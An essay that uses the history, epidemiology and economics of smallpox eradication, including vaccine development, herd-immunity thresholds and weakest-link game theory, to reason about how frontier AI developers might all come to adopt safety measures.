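# Smallpox eradication as a precedent for the universal adoption of AI safety measures

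## Smallpox, its vaccine and the comparison with AI safety

Smallpox is the only human disease that people have deliberately eradicated. A vaccine existed from 1796, but the disease kept spreading until 1977, by which time a campaign led by the World Health Organization (WHO) had got every affected country to stop it. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems may present a similar problem. Somebody may find a way to make these systems safe, but it may do little good until every one of those companies uses it. Smallpox is a relevant comparison because its vaccine is a rare example of a protective technique that was eventually used everywhere it was needed.

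### The disease

The variola virus caused smallpox, which existed for at least 3,000 years, according to WHO's overview, *Smallpox*. Symptoms began 7 to 17 days after infection, with high fever, exhaustion and severe back pain. A rash appeared two or three days later, first on the face and hands. Its bumps filled with fluid, crusted over and fell off. About three in ten patients died, according to *About Smallpox*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many survivors had permanent scars, and some went blind. A milder form, variola minor, killed about 1 percent of patients or fewer.

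People caught smallpox mainly from droplets of saliva during fairly long face-to-face contact, and sometimes from bedding or clothing soiled by a patient's sores. Patients could infect others from the time the first sores appeared in the mouth until the last scab fell off. CDC's *How Smallpox Spreads* estimates that about 60 percent of unvaccinated people fell ill if they lived with a patient or had close contact with one.

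Some traits of smallpox made it easier to eradicate. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history of the campaign, notes that no animal harboured the virus, so it could not return from the wild, and that no human carried it for long. Survivors were immune practically for life. The rash made cases easy to recognise, and people infected without symptoms did not pass the virus on. According to the chapter, these traits and a good vaccine together made smallpox unique among human infections.

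As recently as 1967, by the same chapter's estimates, 10 to 15 million people caught smallpox and 1.5 to 2 million of them died. Health services reported only a fraction of cases. One calculation for India, which had nearly two-thirds of the world's reported cases that year, assumes that about 2 percent were reported. The chapter's estimates imply a death rate of 10 to 20 percent, below CDC's three in ten, probably in part because Brazil, South Africa and some of eastern Africa had mostly the milder variola minor. Smallpox was endemic that year in 31 countries and territories with more than a billion inhabitants, meaning that it kept spreading there without being reintroduced from abroad. It may have killed as many as 300 million people over the twentieth century, according to the history magazine Origins.

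### From the vaccine to the last case

Edward Jenner, an English doctor, noticed that milkmaids who had caught cowpox, a mild related infection, did not catch smallpox. In 1796 he showed that deliberately giving people cowpox protected them too. In 1801 he predicted that the practice must end in "the annihilation of the Small Pox" (quoted in Miller, Barrett and Henderson, *Control and Eradication*). His prediction came true 176 years later, in 1977.

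Vaccination spread quickly, and the industrialised countries had eliminated smallpox by the 1950s. The disease persisted elsewhere because vaccinations often failed, especially in hot climates, and many governments could not sustain a campaign. In 1953 WHO's first director-general, Brock Chisholm, proposed eradicating smallpox to the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of member states that sets WHO's policy and budget. Several countries objected that eradication was not technically feasible. The Soviet Union raised the idea again in 1958, and the Assembly adopted it unanimously in 1959. At the time, 60 percent of the world's people lived where smallpox was endemic.

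The 1959 decision came with very little money. Some 30 countries stopped the disease over the next seven years, according to Miller and his co-authors, but it persisted in the Indian subcontinent, Indonesia, Brazil and most of sub-Saharan Africa. In 1966 the Assembly voted by a very narrow margin to provide special funds for an Intensified Programme that would begin on 1 January 1967 and finish within ten years.

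The eradication programme overran its deadline by less than ten months. Health workers found the last cases in western and central Africa in June 1970, and the Americas were free of endemic smallpox by April 1971. By September 1973, smallpox remained endemic in five countries, which were Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Pakistan stopped transmission in 1974, the other three Asian countries in 1975, and Ethiopia in August 1976, but war refugees had by then carried the virus into Somalia. Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in the Somali port of Merca, developed a rash on 26 October 1977. He had probably caught the disease on a car ride of at most 15 minutes, while guiding two sick children to an isolation camp. His hospital required staff to have the vaccine, but he said thirty years later that he had avoided it because the injection looked painful. He recovered, none of his contacts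 fell ill, and nobody has caught smallpox from a natural source since. An independent commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the World Health Assembly declared it on 8 May 1980.

### Control, elimination and eradication

Control means keeping a disease below the level it would reach if people only looked after themselves. The degree of control can vary, and it lasts only as long as the effort to maintain it. The standard example in Dowdle's *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication* is diarrhoeal disease, which governments reduce to a level they consider acceptable.

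Elimination means ending the spread of a disease within one country or region. The United States had eliminated smallpox long before the Intensified Programme began, with its last natural outbreak in 1949, but it kept vaccinating people because travellers might bring the virus back. In 1968, American doctors and nurses gave about 14 million smallpox vaccinations, and nine people died from complications of the vaccine.

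A disease is eradicated only when every country has eliminated it. If it remains endemic in even one country, it is not eradicated, however few the cases. Unlike elimination in a single country, eradication lets every country safely stop preventive measures such as vaccination, because no traveller can bring the disease back.

Miller and colleagues complain that the field has no generally accepted definitions of these terms and that officials use "elimination" loosely to promote programmes that cannot deliver it. Dowdle notes that in 1997 WHO listed leprosy, river blindness and Chagas disease as candidates for elimination "as public health problems", a phrase that allows some cases to remain. Dowdle also reserves the word "extinction" for an infectious agent that no longer exists even in a laboratory, but has no example of it. The smallpox virus is not extinct, because one laboratory in the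 United States and one in Russia still hold it.

### Best-shot and weakest-link goods

The whole world could share the benefits of both the smallpox vaccine and smallpox eradication, but the two depended on people's efforts in opposite ways. A public good is something that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions, but Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it need not be.

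A weakest-link good depends on whoever does the least. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, offers the picture of a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest stretch. A best-shot good depends on the single most successful effort. In Varian's version the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters. In symbols, if the members of a group contribute x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, then the group gets

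- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ of an ordinary public good,
- min(x₁, …, xₙ) of a weakest-link good,
- max(x₁, …, xₙ) of a best-shot good.

Suppose three neighbours build walls three metres, two metres and one metre high. If these are sections of the same city wall, the city is protected only up to one metre, but if each is a complete city wall, the city is protected up to three metres.

Weakest-link goods are harder to supply in one respect. Varian shows that when some people find effort harder than others do, a system that depends on its weakest member becomes less reliable as the group grows, because each newcomer may be the one who finds effort hardest. But Hirshleifer found that voluntary effort falls less far short of the ideal for weakest-link goods than for ordinary ones, and further short for best-shot goods. People who each build part of a shared wall have a reason to do their share, because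 a neighbour's high stretch won't protect them if their own is low. If one tall wall is enough for everyone, each person can wait for someone else to build it.

Jenner's discovery was a best-shot good, because one doctor succeeded and everyone else could copy him. Eradication was a weakest-link good because, according to Miller and colleagues, any country where smallpox was endemic could prevent it.

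### The comparison with AI safety

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A safety measure is a technique or practice meant to keep an AI model from causing serious harm. Some measures are training techniques. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a newer method, which adds synthetic text to the material a model first learns from, so that the model is more inclined to behave well from the start. Other measures are practices that developers follow, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

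In the strongest version of the comparison with smallpox, finding a safety measure is a best-shot good. If one laboratory works out how to stop a model from deceiving its users, for example, it can publish the method, and no other developer has to repeat the research. Protection is a weakest-link good, at least against harms large enough to cross borders. Even if nine developers adopt the measure, the tenth developer's model can still cause the harm if that developer leaves it out. A world that spent all its effort on discovery could therefore end up roughly where it was with smallpox in 1801, when a vaccine existed but the disease was still spreading.

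*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It argues that better methods will not be enough unless stronger incentives and accountability lead developers to adopt them. If that is right, AI safety falls short at least partly because developers do not use the methods they already have. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference of AI scientists from several parts of the world, identified some common ground in research results that competing developers would benefit from sharing widely.

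Sharing a method is easier than using it, however. Researchers use the term "safety tax" for the extra work and lost capability that a safety measure imposes on the developer, and *Alignment Pretraining* predicts that developers will favour measures with a low tax. Those measures may not be the good ones. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compared training techniques by the ways in which each could fail, and concluded that the low-tax ones, including RLHF, share almost all their failure modes. Some techniques with a higher tax avoid those failures, but according to the paper, private frontier developers are unlikely to accept a high tax because they fear falling behind. The comparison with smallpox looks weak here, because the smallpox vaccine worked and was cheap by the 1960s, and no health ministry had to worry that vaccinating its people would let a rival country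 get ahead.

*Lessons and Benefits*, by WHO's own historians, warns that the smallpox programme "cannot serve as a template" even for other diseases, since every disease spreads in its own way and needs its own methods. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calls smallpox eradication perhaps the greatest achievement of international cooperation. He argues that in theory countries had no reason to leave the work to others, but finds that the money was still hard to raise and that success was not inevitable.

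The first question is why eradication succeeded after 1967, when a vaccine had already been available for more than a century and a half. Possible reasons include the disease's own weaknesses, the field methods, the money, WHO's coordination and luck. This question comes first because features that were present but made no difference are no guide to other cases. The second question is whether AI safety shares the features that did make a difference.

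## Why the vaccine alone did not end smallpox for 180 years

Edward Jenner took his vaccine from a fresh sore in 1796, and vaccine of this kind often spoiled on the way to hot countries. The vaccine that health workers used after 1967 was a dry powder that kept for more than a month in tropical heat, and people who could not read could learn to give it. Scientists and vaccine makers took about 170 years to make these improvements, and weak health services and official indifference added to the delay.

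### Jenner's experiment

English doctors already protected people from smallpox by variolation. They scratched material from a smallpox patient's sores into a healthy person's skin, which usually caused a mild case and left the person immune. Variolation killed 1 percent or fewer of those who received it, while smallpox killed about 20 percent of those who caught it naturally, according to *Edward Jenner's Vaccine* (1997) by Donald Henderson, who ran WHO's smallpox unit during the eradication campaign. But a variolated person could still infect others with ordinary smallpox.

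Variolation also gave Jenner his evidence. Some of his country patients did not react to it however hard he tried, and he found that they had once caught cowpox from milking. On 14 May 1796 he took fluid from a cowpox sore on the hand of a young woman, Sarah Nelmes, and put it into the arm of James Phipps, a labourer's eight-year-old son. About six weeks later he variolated the boy, who did not develop smallpox. The president of the Royal Society advised him not to risk his reputation on a single case. Cowpox was rare, so Jenner could not repeat the experiment until 1798. By Henderson's count, he then vaccinated about 15 people and tested only four of them by variolation. He published at his own expense that September.

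That was thin evidence, but other doctors could easily check it. *Early Efforts at Control*, a chapter of WHO's official history, reports that by 1803 German doctors had tested the vaccine by variolating more than 8,000 of 17,000 vaccinated people. *War Against Smallpox*, a history of Jenner's discovery, calls the earlier spread of variolation, notably in the European colonies, a "launching pad" for vaccination. When Jenner predicted in 1801 that vaccination would end smallpox, he estimated that at least 100,000 people in Britain had already been vaccinated. Protection faded over the years, so a country that relied on vaccination had to keep revaccinating its people, but Jenner believed until his death in 1823 that one vaccination protected a person for life.

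### From arm to arm

The vaccine was a living virus, and at first the surest way to keep it alive was to pass it from person to person. A vaccinator scratched it into a child's arm, waited about a week for a blister to form, and used the fluid to vaccinate the next child. Each chain needed a new unvaccinated person every week, and a single failed vaccination could break it. The Balmis expedition, which King Charles IV of Spain sent in 1803, took 20 orphans on board so that vaccinators could pass the virus from one to another at sea. It brought vaccine to Spanish America, the Philippines and China.

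Doctors also sent each other vaccine dried on threads, glass or ivory points. Some survived long journeys, but Jenner's shipments to India around the Cape failed, as did many from Batavia (now Jakarta) to Japan. Henderson explains that heat, damp and ultraviolet light killed the virus, and that nobody yet understood this well. Losing the vaccine was especially serious in Asia or America, because cowpox occurred naturally only in Europe and a replacement had to come by sailing ship.

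Passing fluid between children could spread other diseases too. In 1861 vaccinators in Rivalta, Italy, used material from a child with unrecognised syphilis on 63 others, and more than 40 of them developed the disease.

Even so, vaccination worked where governments could keep it going. Several European states had made it compulsory for infants by 1821, and cases fell sharply. But epidemics returned in the 1820s and 1830s, and those set off by the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 killed at least half a million Europeans. In what is now the developing world, Henderson writes, smallpox continued "effectively unchecked" through the nineteenth century.

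### Calves and glycerol

Doctors in Naples were growing vaccine on calves as early as 1805, but the method was little known elsewhere until a medical congress in Lyon in 1864, when the syphilis cases were still fresh in people's minds. In the later version of the method, workers shaved and scratched an animal's flank, rubbed in virus, and scraped off the infected skin four or five days later. They then ground up this pulp and mixed it with glycerol. One calf could provide tens of thousands of doses, and vaccinators no longer had to find a new child each week. Sometime in the nineteenth century, for reasons that remain unclear, a related virus called vaccinia replaced cowpox in most vaccine.

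Glycerol reduced the number of bacteria and helped the vaccine stick to the skin, but it also killed the virus rather quickly at temperatures above freezing. Although this mattered little in a cool country with refrigerators, *Developments in Vaccination and Control Between 1900 and 1966*, another chapter of the official history, calls it an important cause of failure in the tropics.

A vaccination "takes" when the virus multiplies in the skin and makes the person immune. In 1919, medical officers in East Africa complained that even the best vaccine took in only 7 to 20 percent of people who had never been vaccinated. When researchers in Madras revaccinated people around 1960, fresh liquid vaccine took in 27 percent and freeze-dried vaccine in 63 percent. To keep the liquid vaccine cold, vaccinators in Peru carried it in kerosene refrigerators on the backs of mules.

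### Drying the vaccine

The virus survives heat much better when dry, and by the 1920s two groups had made dried vaccines that worked in the tropics. In Batavia, Otten dried vaccine from water buffaloes in a vacuum over sulphuric acid. After 16 to 30 months at room temperature there, or a year at 37°C, about 80 percent of his preparations still worked in at least three-quarters of first vaccinations. In Paris, Wurtz and Camus freeze-dried the vaccine by freezing it and then removing the ice as vapour under vacuum. The Vaccine Institute in Paris sent about 10 million doses a year to France's African colonies between 1920 and 1940.

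Both vaccines seem to have reduced smallpox. Otten's helped the Netherlands East Indies (now Indonesia) eliminate the disease in 1937, although it later came back. When the eradication campaign reached western Africa in 1967, its staff found smallpox less of a problem in the former French colonies, partly because of the dried vaccine. But few other countries used such vaccines. Otten's varied from batch to batch, often contained many bacteria and was hard to mix with liquid again, and neither method suited large-scale production.

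In 1948 the director of the Lister Institute in England asked Leslie Collier, a graduate student, to make a vaccine that could withstand tropical temperatures. Collier decided that it must stay potent for at least a month at 37°C, be simple enough for vaccinators with little technical training to mix safely, and be cheap to make in bulk.

Collier first found that freeze-dried batches of ordinary vaccine varied greatly, and that removing some of the impurities with a centrifuge made them more uniform. Bacteria were a harder problem. He had to kill them before drying, which would preserve them along with the virus. Phenol killed them without harming the virus in liquid, but during freezing it came out of solution and collected in concentrations strong enough to kill the virus. He tried many additives and found that 5 percent peptone, a cheap protein product, prevented this damage and preserved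 the vaccine better than any of the others.

The Lister Institute was ready for full production of Collier's vaccine by 1953. WHO then arranged a comparison with a freeze-dried vaccine from the Michigan health department, using stored samples to vaccinate Royal Air Force personnel. Collier's vaccine took every time after storage for 64 weeks at 37°C or even 45°C. The Michigan vaccine took in 72 percent of people after 16 weeks at 37°C and in 10 percent after 32 weeks.

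### A needle for any vaccinator

A vaccinator still had to get the virus into the right layer of skin. Traditionally, vaccinators scratched the skin or pressed the side of a needle against it repeatedly through a drop of vaccine. Many pressed too lightly. In the Indian subcontinent, some used a rotary lancet, a spiked disc whose wounds were so painful that people often refused vaccination.

Benjamin Rubin of Wyeth Laboratories, an American vaccine maker, began experimenting with textile needles in 1961 and had the idea of grinding down the eye of a sewing needle to make a two-pronged fork. When a vaccinator dips this bifurcated needle into the vaccine, capillary action holds a droplet between the prongs, as it holds ink in a pen nib. The vaccinator holds the needle at right angles to the upper arm and makes 15 quick jabs in a spot about 5 millimetres across. The prongs' flat shape stops them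 from going too deep, and a trace of blood shows that the jabs were hard enough.

The droplet held about 0.0025 millilitres of vaccine, compared with 0.01 millilitres for the older methods, so the same supply could vaccinate four times as many people. In trials in Egypt, Kenya and Liberia, 98 to 100 percent of first vaccinations with the needle were successful. Even an illiterate vaccinator found the method very easy to learn, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, a chapter of the official history.

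Wyeth had designed the needle to be used once, which would have cost the campaign too much. WHO had it made shorter, thinner and of harder steel, so that vaccinators could sterilise it in a flame dozens of times. The new version cost half a US cent in 1970, and Wyeth charged no royalties on needles made for WHO. Vaccinators also needed a plastic case to boil their needles in. Manufacturers in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan produced one after WHO failed to get it from firms in Switzerland and the United States.

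The jet injector, a pedal-powered gun that shot vaccine into the skin without a needle, was faster than the bifurcated needle. In a 1965 trial in Brazil, a team using jet injectors vaccinated 44.5 people per worker per hour, against 8 for a team using the multiple-pressure method. But the guns needed skilled repair. They worked well in Brazil, western Africa and Zaire, where programmes either had mechanics or were giving another vaccine at the same time. Elsewhere, the bifurcated needle had replaced them by 1969.

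### What the tests found

WHO set standards for smallpox vaccine in 1959 and tightened them in 1965. Laboratories measured the vaccine's strength by putting a diluted sample on the membrane of a chick embryo and counting the spots, or pocks, that grew. Each millilitre of vaccine had to contain enough virus to make 100 million pocks, even after four weeks at 37°C.

Few people checked whether producers met this standard. WHO tested only the vaccine that countries donated to it, which was less than 2 percent of what the endemic countries needed, and it sometimes took more than a year to report a result. Some producers did not test their vaccine's strength. Others vaccinated ten children and were satisfied if nine of the vaccinations took, but vaccine with about a thirtieth of the required strength could pass that test. Weak vaccine was especially misleading in revaccination, because health workers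 often treated the lack of a reaction as proof that the person was already immune.

In February 1967 WHO's smallpox unit sent questionnaires to 77 laboratories, and 59 replied. Only 31 reported that their last three batches had all been strong enough when fresh, and only 16 that all three had passed the heat test. Many packed their vaccine in large containers, which were cheaper to dry but wasteful in small villages because vaccinators had to throw away whatever was left at the end of the day. A Dutch laboratory working for WHO then tested samples independently. Of 35 batches meant for the eradication programme, 22 failed, including some from industrialised countries. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme* concludes that at most 10 percent of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met the standard. Most of these countries therefore still lacked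 a good vaccine 14 years after Collier had made one.

The Dutch laboratory and another in Toronto then tested vaccine from all over the world. At first the four-week heat test delayed approvals. In 1969 WHO found that every batch strong enough after an hour at 100°C also passed the longer test, so WHO could approve most good vaccine far sooner. The share of samples that met the standard rose from 36 percent in 1967 to 78 percent in 1969 and 94 percent in 1973.

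*Lessons and Benefits* reports that the campaign also required vaccinators to succeed in at least 95 percent of first vaccinations, and that 99 percent was usual under the best conditions. Few health services had checked their results before 1967, although supervisors could do so without a laboratory, because a successful vaccination produced a distinctive pustule within a week and usually left a permanent scar.

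### Helping endemic countries make their own

The endemic countries needed more vaccine than WHO could get from donations alone. Bangladesh, India and Indonesia had about half the population of all the countries where smallpox was endemic in the late 1960s. Many of the countries involved already had laboratories, and smallpox vaccine was the easiest of the common vaccines to make.

In March 1968 WHO brought experienced producers together to write a manual on making the vaccine. They chose the old method of growing virus on animal skin over newer ones using eggs or cultured cells, because producers in poorer countries already knew it and the newer vaccines did not yet withstand heat well enough. The Lister Institute had the best technology, but vaccine sales helped pay for its research, and it would not let the group visit for fear of giving away trade secrets. It let the head of its vaccine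 department advise them. Henderson credits Collier himself with publishing his methods in full and helping any laboratory that asked.

Laboratories also received starter virus, reference samples to test their own vaccine against, equipment and repeated visits from consultants. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* reports that by 1971 the endemic regions were making about 250 million doses a year, and that all the vaccine in every national programme except Brazil's met the standard. India later had enough to donate some.

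Local production did not work everywhere. WHO advised countries with fewer than 10 million people against it, because a laboratory could make a year's supply for them in a few months. Laboratories in Ethiopia, Rwanda and Zaire gave up after poor test results, and efforts in Nigeria and Pakistan failed. Guinea made good vaccine but almost stopped production in 1971, when its WHO adviser left. Kenya's laboratory succeeded technically but could not sell vaccine to neighbouring countries, because WHO was giving it away. WHO solved this by supplying the laboratory with materials in return for donated vaccine.

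### Why rich countries succeeded first

Europe and North America eliminated endemic smallpox by the early 1950s with liquid vaccine, some of it weaker than it should have been. This worked because they had refrigerators, good transport and health services that kept vaccinating year after year. US officials attributed the control of smallpox in the early 1930s mainly to refrigeration.

Shortcomings in the vaccine itself were a serious obstacle in poorer countries. The better results in the Netherlands East Indies and French Africa suggest this, although those colonies may have differed from their neighbours in other ways. *Lessons and Benefits* provides similar evidence from after 1967, reporting that good vaccine and the bifurcated needle sharply reduced smallpox in most countries, even some whose programmes were not fully satisfactory.

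Weak health services were a separate problem. Many health centres kept using vaccine for days after mixing it, although it had to be used within one day. In the early 1960s several countries reported vaccinating at least half their people every year but still had a great deal of smallpox, partly because nobody supervised the work. Brazil's vaccine often failed the heat test, but the country still eliminated smallpox, largely because its workers stored and transported the vaccine carefully.

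The third cause was that smallpox was a low priority. In countries where most smallpox was the milder variola minor, such as Brazil, governments ranked it below other health problems. Low priority probably also explains much of the delay after 1953. By then scientists knew how to make a heat-stable vaccine, and from 1959 WHO had a written standard for one, but hardly anyone checked the vaccine that vaccinators were using. WHO's historians find this neglect "difficult to understand".

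It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, because the campaign tackled all three at once. Until the early 1950s, the lack of a suitable vaccine may have been enough on its own to keep smallpox going in much of the tropics. After that, the main problem was getting people to make, test and use the vaccine properly.

Henderson argues that proving a vaccine can work is only the first step, and that the campaign could not have succeeded without a cheap, pure and heat-stable product. Collier's method, like Jenner's discovery, was a best-shot good. But a village got no benefit from the best vaccine if its own vaccinator had a dead batch or pressed too lightly. The vaccine had to be re-engineered for its least equipped users, who had no refrigerator, no repair shop and little training. If AI safety is similar, a method that works in the laboratory that invented it may need much more work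 before less expert developers can use it reliably.

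## Why every country had to stop the disease

A working vaccine protects the person who receives it. To end smallpox in a country, vaccinators had to protect enough people that each patient infected fewer than one other person on average. To eradicate the disease, they had to do the same in every country where it was endemic.

### How many people must be immune

The basic reproduction number, written R0, is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Suppose that a share p of the population is immune and that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Then a share p of the people whom a patient would otherwise have infected are immune, and the patient infects on average only

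R = (1 − p) × R0

people. The number of cases shrinks when R is below 1, which happens when

p > 1 − 1/R0.

In *Global Disease Eradication*, the economist Scott Barrett derives the immunity threshold, the share of people who must be immune for the disease to die out, as 1 − 1/R0. R0 is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 5, the threshold is 1 − 1/5, or 80 percent. The other 20 percent need no vaccination because the virus dies out before it reaches most of them, an effect epidemiologists call herd immunity.

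To reach the threshold, 80 percent of people must be immune, and a vaccinated person is immune only if the vaccination took. With a take rate of 98 percent, as in some trials of the bifurcated needle, vaccinators must reach about 82 percent of the population. With a take rate of 60 percent, even vaccinating everybody would not be enough. Each patient would still infect 0.4 × 5 = 2 others, and cases would at first double with every round of infection. Some vaccine was much worse. According to *Somalia and Djibouti*, a chapter of WHO's official history, a 1967 study in Somalia found that only 14 percent of first vaccinations had taken.

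A country that barely passes the herd immunity threshold may wait a long time for the last case. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) notes that a disease takes twice as long to disappear if each case infects 0.75 people as it does if each case infects 0.5. With an R0 of 5, each case infects 0.75 people at 85 percent immunity and 0.5 at 90 percent.

The value of 5 is only an illustration. Barrett describes the R0 of smallpox as especially low, and gives figures of about 6 for polio and more than twice that for measles, which put their thresholds at about 83 percent and over 92 percent. *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination* (Perisic and Bauch, 2009) simulates a generic infection with a death rate and timing like those of smallpox. Each patient has ten close contacts on average and a 2 percent chance per day of infecting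 each of them, for about 19 days. That implies a lower R0, roughly 3.2, and a threshold of 69 percent. R0 is higher where people live closer together, so no single number could be right everywhere. Barrett gives this as one reason why smallpox was harder to eliminate in the Indian subcontinent than in Africa.

Bangladesh, which was East Pakistan until December 1971, provides a rough check on the formula. After a large epidemic there in 1958, an American team estimated that 60 to 70 percent of people had vaccination scars, but it found no relation between an area's level of immunity and the severity of its epidemic. The team suggested counting unvaccinated people per square mile instead. Bangladesh was so crowded that even a well-vaccinated district had many susceptible people within reach of a patient.

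In 1967 researchers examined 103,539 people in Matlab, a rural district, and found scars on 80.8 percent of them. Matlab had still had 30 outbreaks, with 119 cases, in the previous year. Most of these outbreaks soon ended by themselves, 24 of them after fewer than two rounds of infection. *Bangladesh*, another chapter of the official history, reports that the researchers traced 22 of the outbreaks and found that 21 had come from outside the area, mostly from large cities. Smallpox was dying out in Matlab, roughly as the formula predicts, but it kept being brought back from places where it was still spreading.

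### The least protected country

Countries stand in the same relation to each other as Matlab and the cities. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the immune shares of the populations of all the endemic countries, Barrett's condition for eradication is

min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/R0.

Suppose R0 is 5 and three countries have immunity levels of 95, 95 and 60 percent. Their average is 83 percent, which would be enough if their people mixed as one population. They do not, so the disease persists in the third country. If R0 differs between countries, each has to reach its own threshold. Barrett therefore concludes in *Eradication versus control* that eradication depends on the place with the least favourable conditions. The American team in East Pakistan had similarly written in 1960 that global eradication would be feasible only if the hardest countries were likely to succeed, and had named Pakistan as one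 of them.

Botswana, Bangladesh and Somalia had all been free of endemic smallpox when the virus came back from a neighbour. Botswana had recorded only one case in six years and had let vaccination lapse. In January 1971 a WHO adviser found that 80 percent of its pre-school children had no vaccination scar. Klepac and colleagues write that people generally feel safer as cases become rare, while the number who could catch the disease grows. Smallpox was still spreading just across the border, in South Africa's Transvaal Province, and many people travelled between the two countries. The virus reached Botswana by March 1971, but an adequate programme did not start until 1972. Botswana had 1,122 cases, two of them fatal, before transmission stopped in November 1973. According to *Southern Africa*, a chapter of the official history, one fear was that smallpox would spread to parts of Angola that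 health workers could not enter because of civil war.

Health workers in Bangladesh stopped smallpox in August 1970. When civil war began in March 1971, 10 million refugees fled to India. Several refugee camps there, including the largest, near Calcutta, vaccinated few of the new arrivals. Smallpox broke out in November, but staff mistook it for something else, and nobody tried to contain it until late January 1972. By then thousands of refugees, many of them with smallpox, had been going home every day for weeks, at the start of the season when the disease spread fastest. Bangladesh did not stop transmission again until October 1975. WHO's historians estimate that vaccinating the people in those camps, perhaps 300,000 in all, would have prevented 223,000 cases and more than 40,000 deaths.

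Somalia had had no endemic smallpox since about 1962. Its vaccinators reached at best 60 to 80 percent of settled people, and only 10 to 20 percent of the nomads in the south. Somali nomads moved freely across the border with Ethiopia, through the Ogaden desert. In September 1976, seven weeks after Ethiopia's last outbreak, five cases appeared in Mogadishu among nomads who had recently come from Ethiopia. The Lasker Foundation's *World Health Organization* describes the containment of these cases as rapid and thorough. But the following March, health workers began a nationwide search and found smallpox throughout southern Somalia, which recorded 3,229 cases in 1977.

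This reinfection was also expensive. WHO spent about US$99,000 on smallpox in Somalia in 1976 and US$2.2 million in 1977. About 95 percent of its spending there between 1967 and 1979 came in the last three years. The CDC treated Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia and Djibouti as one epidemiological unit because the Ogaden desert connected them. The weakest link was this desert, which nomads crossed without regard to borders and which no government had covered well.

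### Four games between countries

One country could spoil the result for all, so it matters whether each had a reason to eliminate the disease. A country can stop vaccinating only once all the others have eliminated the disease too, so how much it gains from elimination depends on what the others do. Economists call this kind of situation a game, and its likely outcomes are its Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

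*Eradication versus control* distinguishes four cases. The table illustrates them with invented numbers for two identical countries. Each number is one country's gain or loss compared with a world in which both only control the disease.

| Case | It eliminates alone | Only its neighbour eliminates | Both eliminate | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eradication not worth it | −3 | 1 | −1 | Neither eliminates |
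| Each country acts alone | 1 | 1 | 3 | Both eliminate |
| Coordination game | −2 | 1 | 3 | Both or neither |
| Prisoner's dilemma | −2 | 4 | 3 | Neither eliminates |

In the coordination game, a country that expects its neighbour to do nothing will also do nothing, since a payoff of 0 is better than −2. If it expects its neighbour to eliminate the disease, it prefers to do so too, since 3 is better than 1. Both countries want the outcome that gives them 3, and to reach it, each only needs to be sure that the other will eliminate the disease.

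The prisoner's dilemma differs in one payoff. A country whose neighbour has eliminated the disease now gains 4 by holding back and only 3 by eliminating it too. Assurance makes things worse here, because a country that is certain its neighbour will act has the most to gain from holding back. Both countries therefore hold back and get 0 each, when they could have had 3 each.

Barrett stresses the difference between a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma because WHO can recommend measures but cannot punish a country that ignores them. It could help countries coordinate, but it could not enforce a solution to a prisoner's dilemma. The same distinction applies to AI developers. If they are in a coordination game, reliable information about each other's safety measures might be enough, but a prisoner's dilemma would require someone able to penalise a developer that doesn't adopt them.

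### Why the last country may not finish

Imagine that a disease survives in only one country. Eliminating it would cost that country C once, and would save it B a year and the rest of the world W a year. If r is the discount rate, a saving of B every year for ever is worth B/r today. The country has a reason to finish if

B/r > C,

but the world as a whole gains if

(B + W)/r > C.

Suppose that eliminating smallpox would cost a country US$20 million and save it US$0.3 million a year, while saving the rest of the world US$100 million a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the savings are worth US$10 million to the country, half the cost, and more than US$3 billion to the world. Left to itself, the country will not eliminate the disease, even though the world as a whole would gain far more than the cost.

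In Barrett's model, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection depends on how many people are susceptible at home and abroad. When neighbouring countries vaccinate more, fewer infected travellers arrive, so a country's best response is to vaccinate less. Economists call such efforts strategic substitutes. Barrett expects every country to vaccinate too little as a result, and suggests that cheaper vaccine may do more for ordinary disease control than an agreement nobody can enforce.

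This qualifies Hirshleifer's finding that voluntary effort comes fairly close to the ideal for weakest-link goods. Unlike the owner of a low stretch of city wall, the last country with a disease benefits from its neighbours' efforts, because it imports fewer cases. Eradication is a weakest-link good, but protection from imported cases before eradication is not. A country that already has most of that protection may be content with it.

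But a country can stop vaccinating for good only once every country has eliminated the disease, so the last country with the disease has an added incentive to eliminate it. The countries are in a coordination game if the saving from ending vaccination is large enough, and in a prisoner's dilemma otherwise.

Eradication saved a lot of money for countries that vaccinated heavily. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either eradication or a low vaccination rate, never a permanently high one. A country that keeps vaccination just below the elimination threshold pays almost the full cost of elimination every year, indefinitely. Rich countries were in a similar position in the 1960s. The United States alone spent about US$150 million a year keeping smallpox out.

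### India's reasons to act

India had most of the world's reported cases in 1967, so its incentives mattered more than any other country's. Barrett estimates that India gained about US$150 million a year from eradication, mostly from infections avoided, and that the added cost of elimination was only about US$17 million.

Estimates of the gain vary a great deal. *Lessons and Benefits* puts India's loss from smallpox in 1967 at US$722 million, of which about US$700 million was the future output of people who died. But elimination was worth its cost even without counting that lost output. By the same chapter's figures, India spent about US$10 million that year on vaccination and US$12 million on caring for patients, which together exceeded the whole added cost of elimination.

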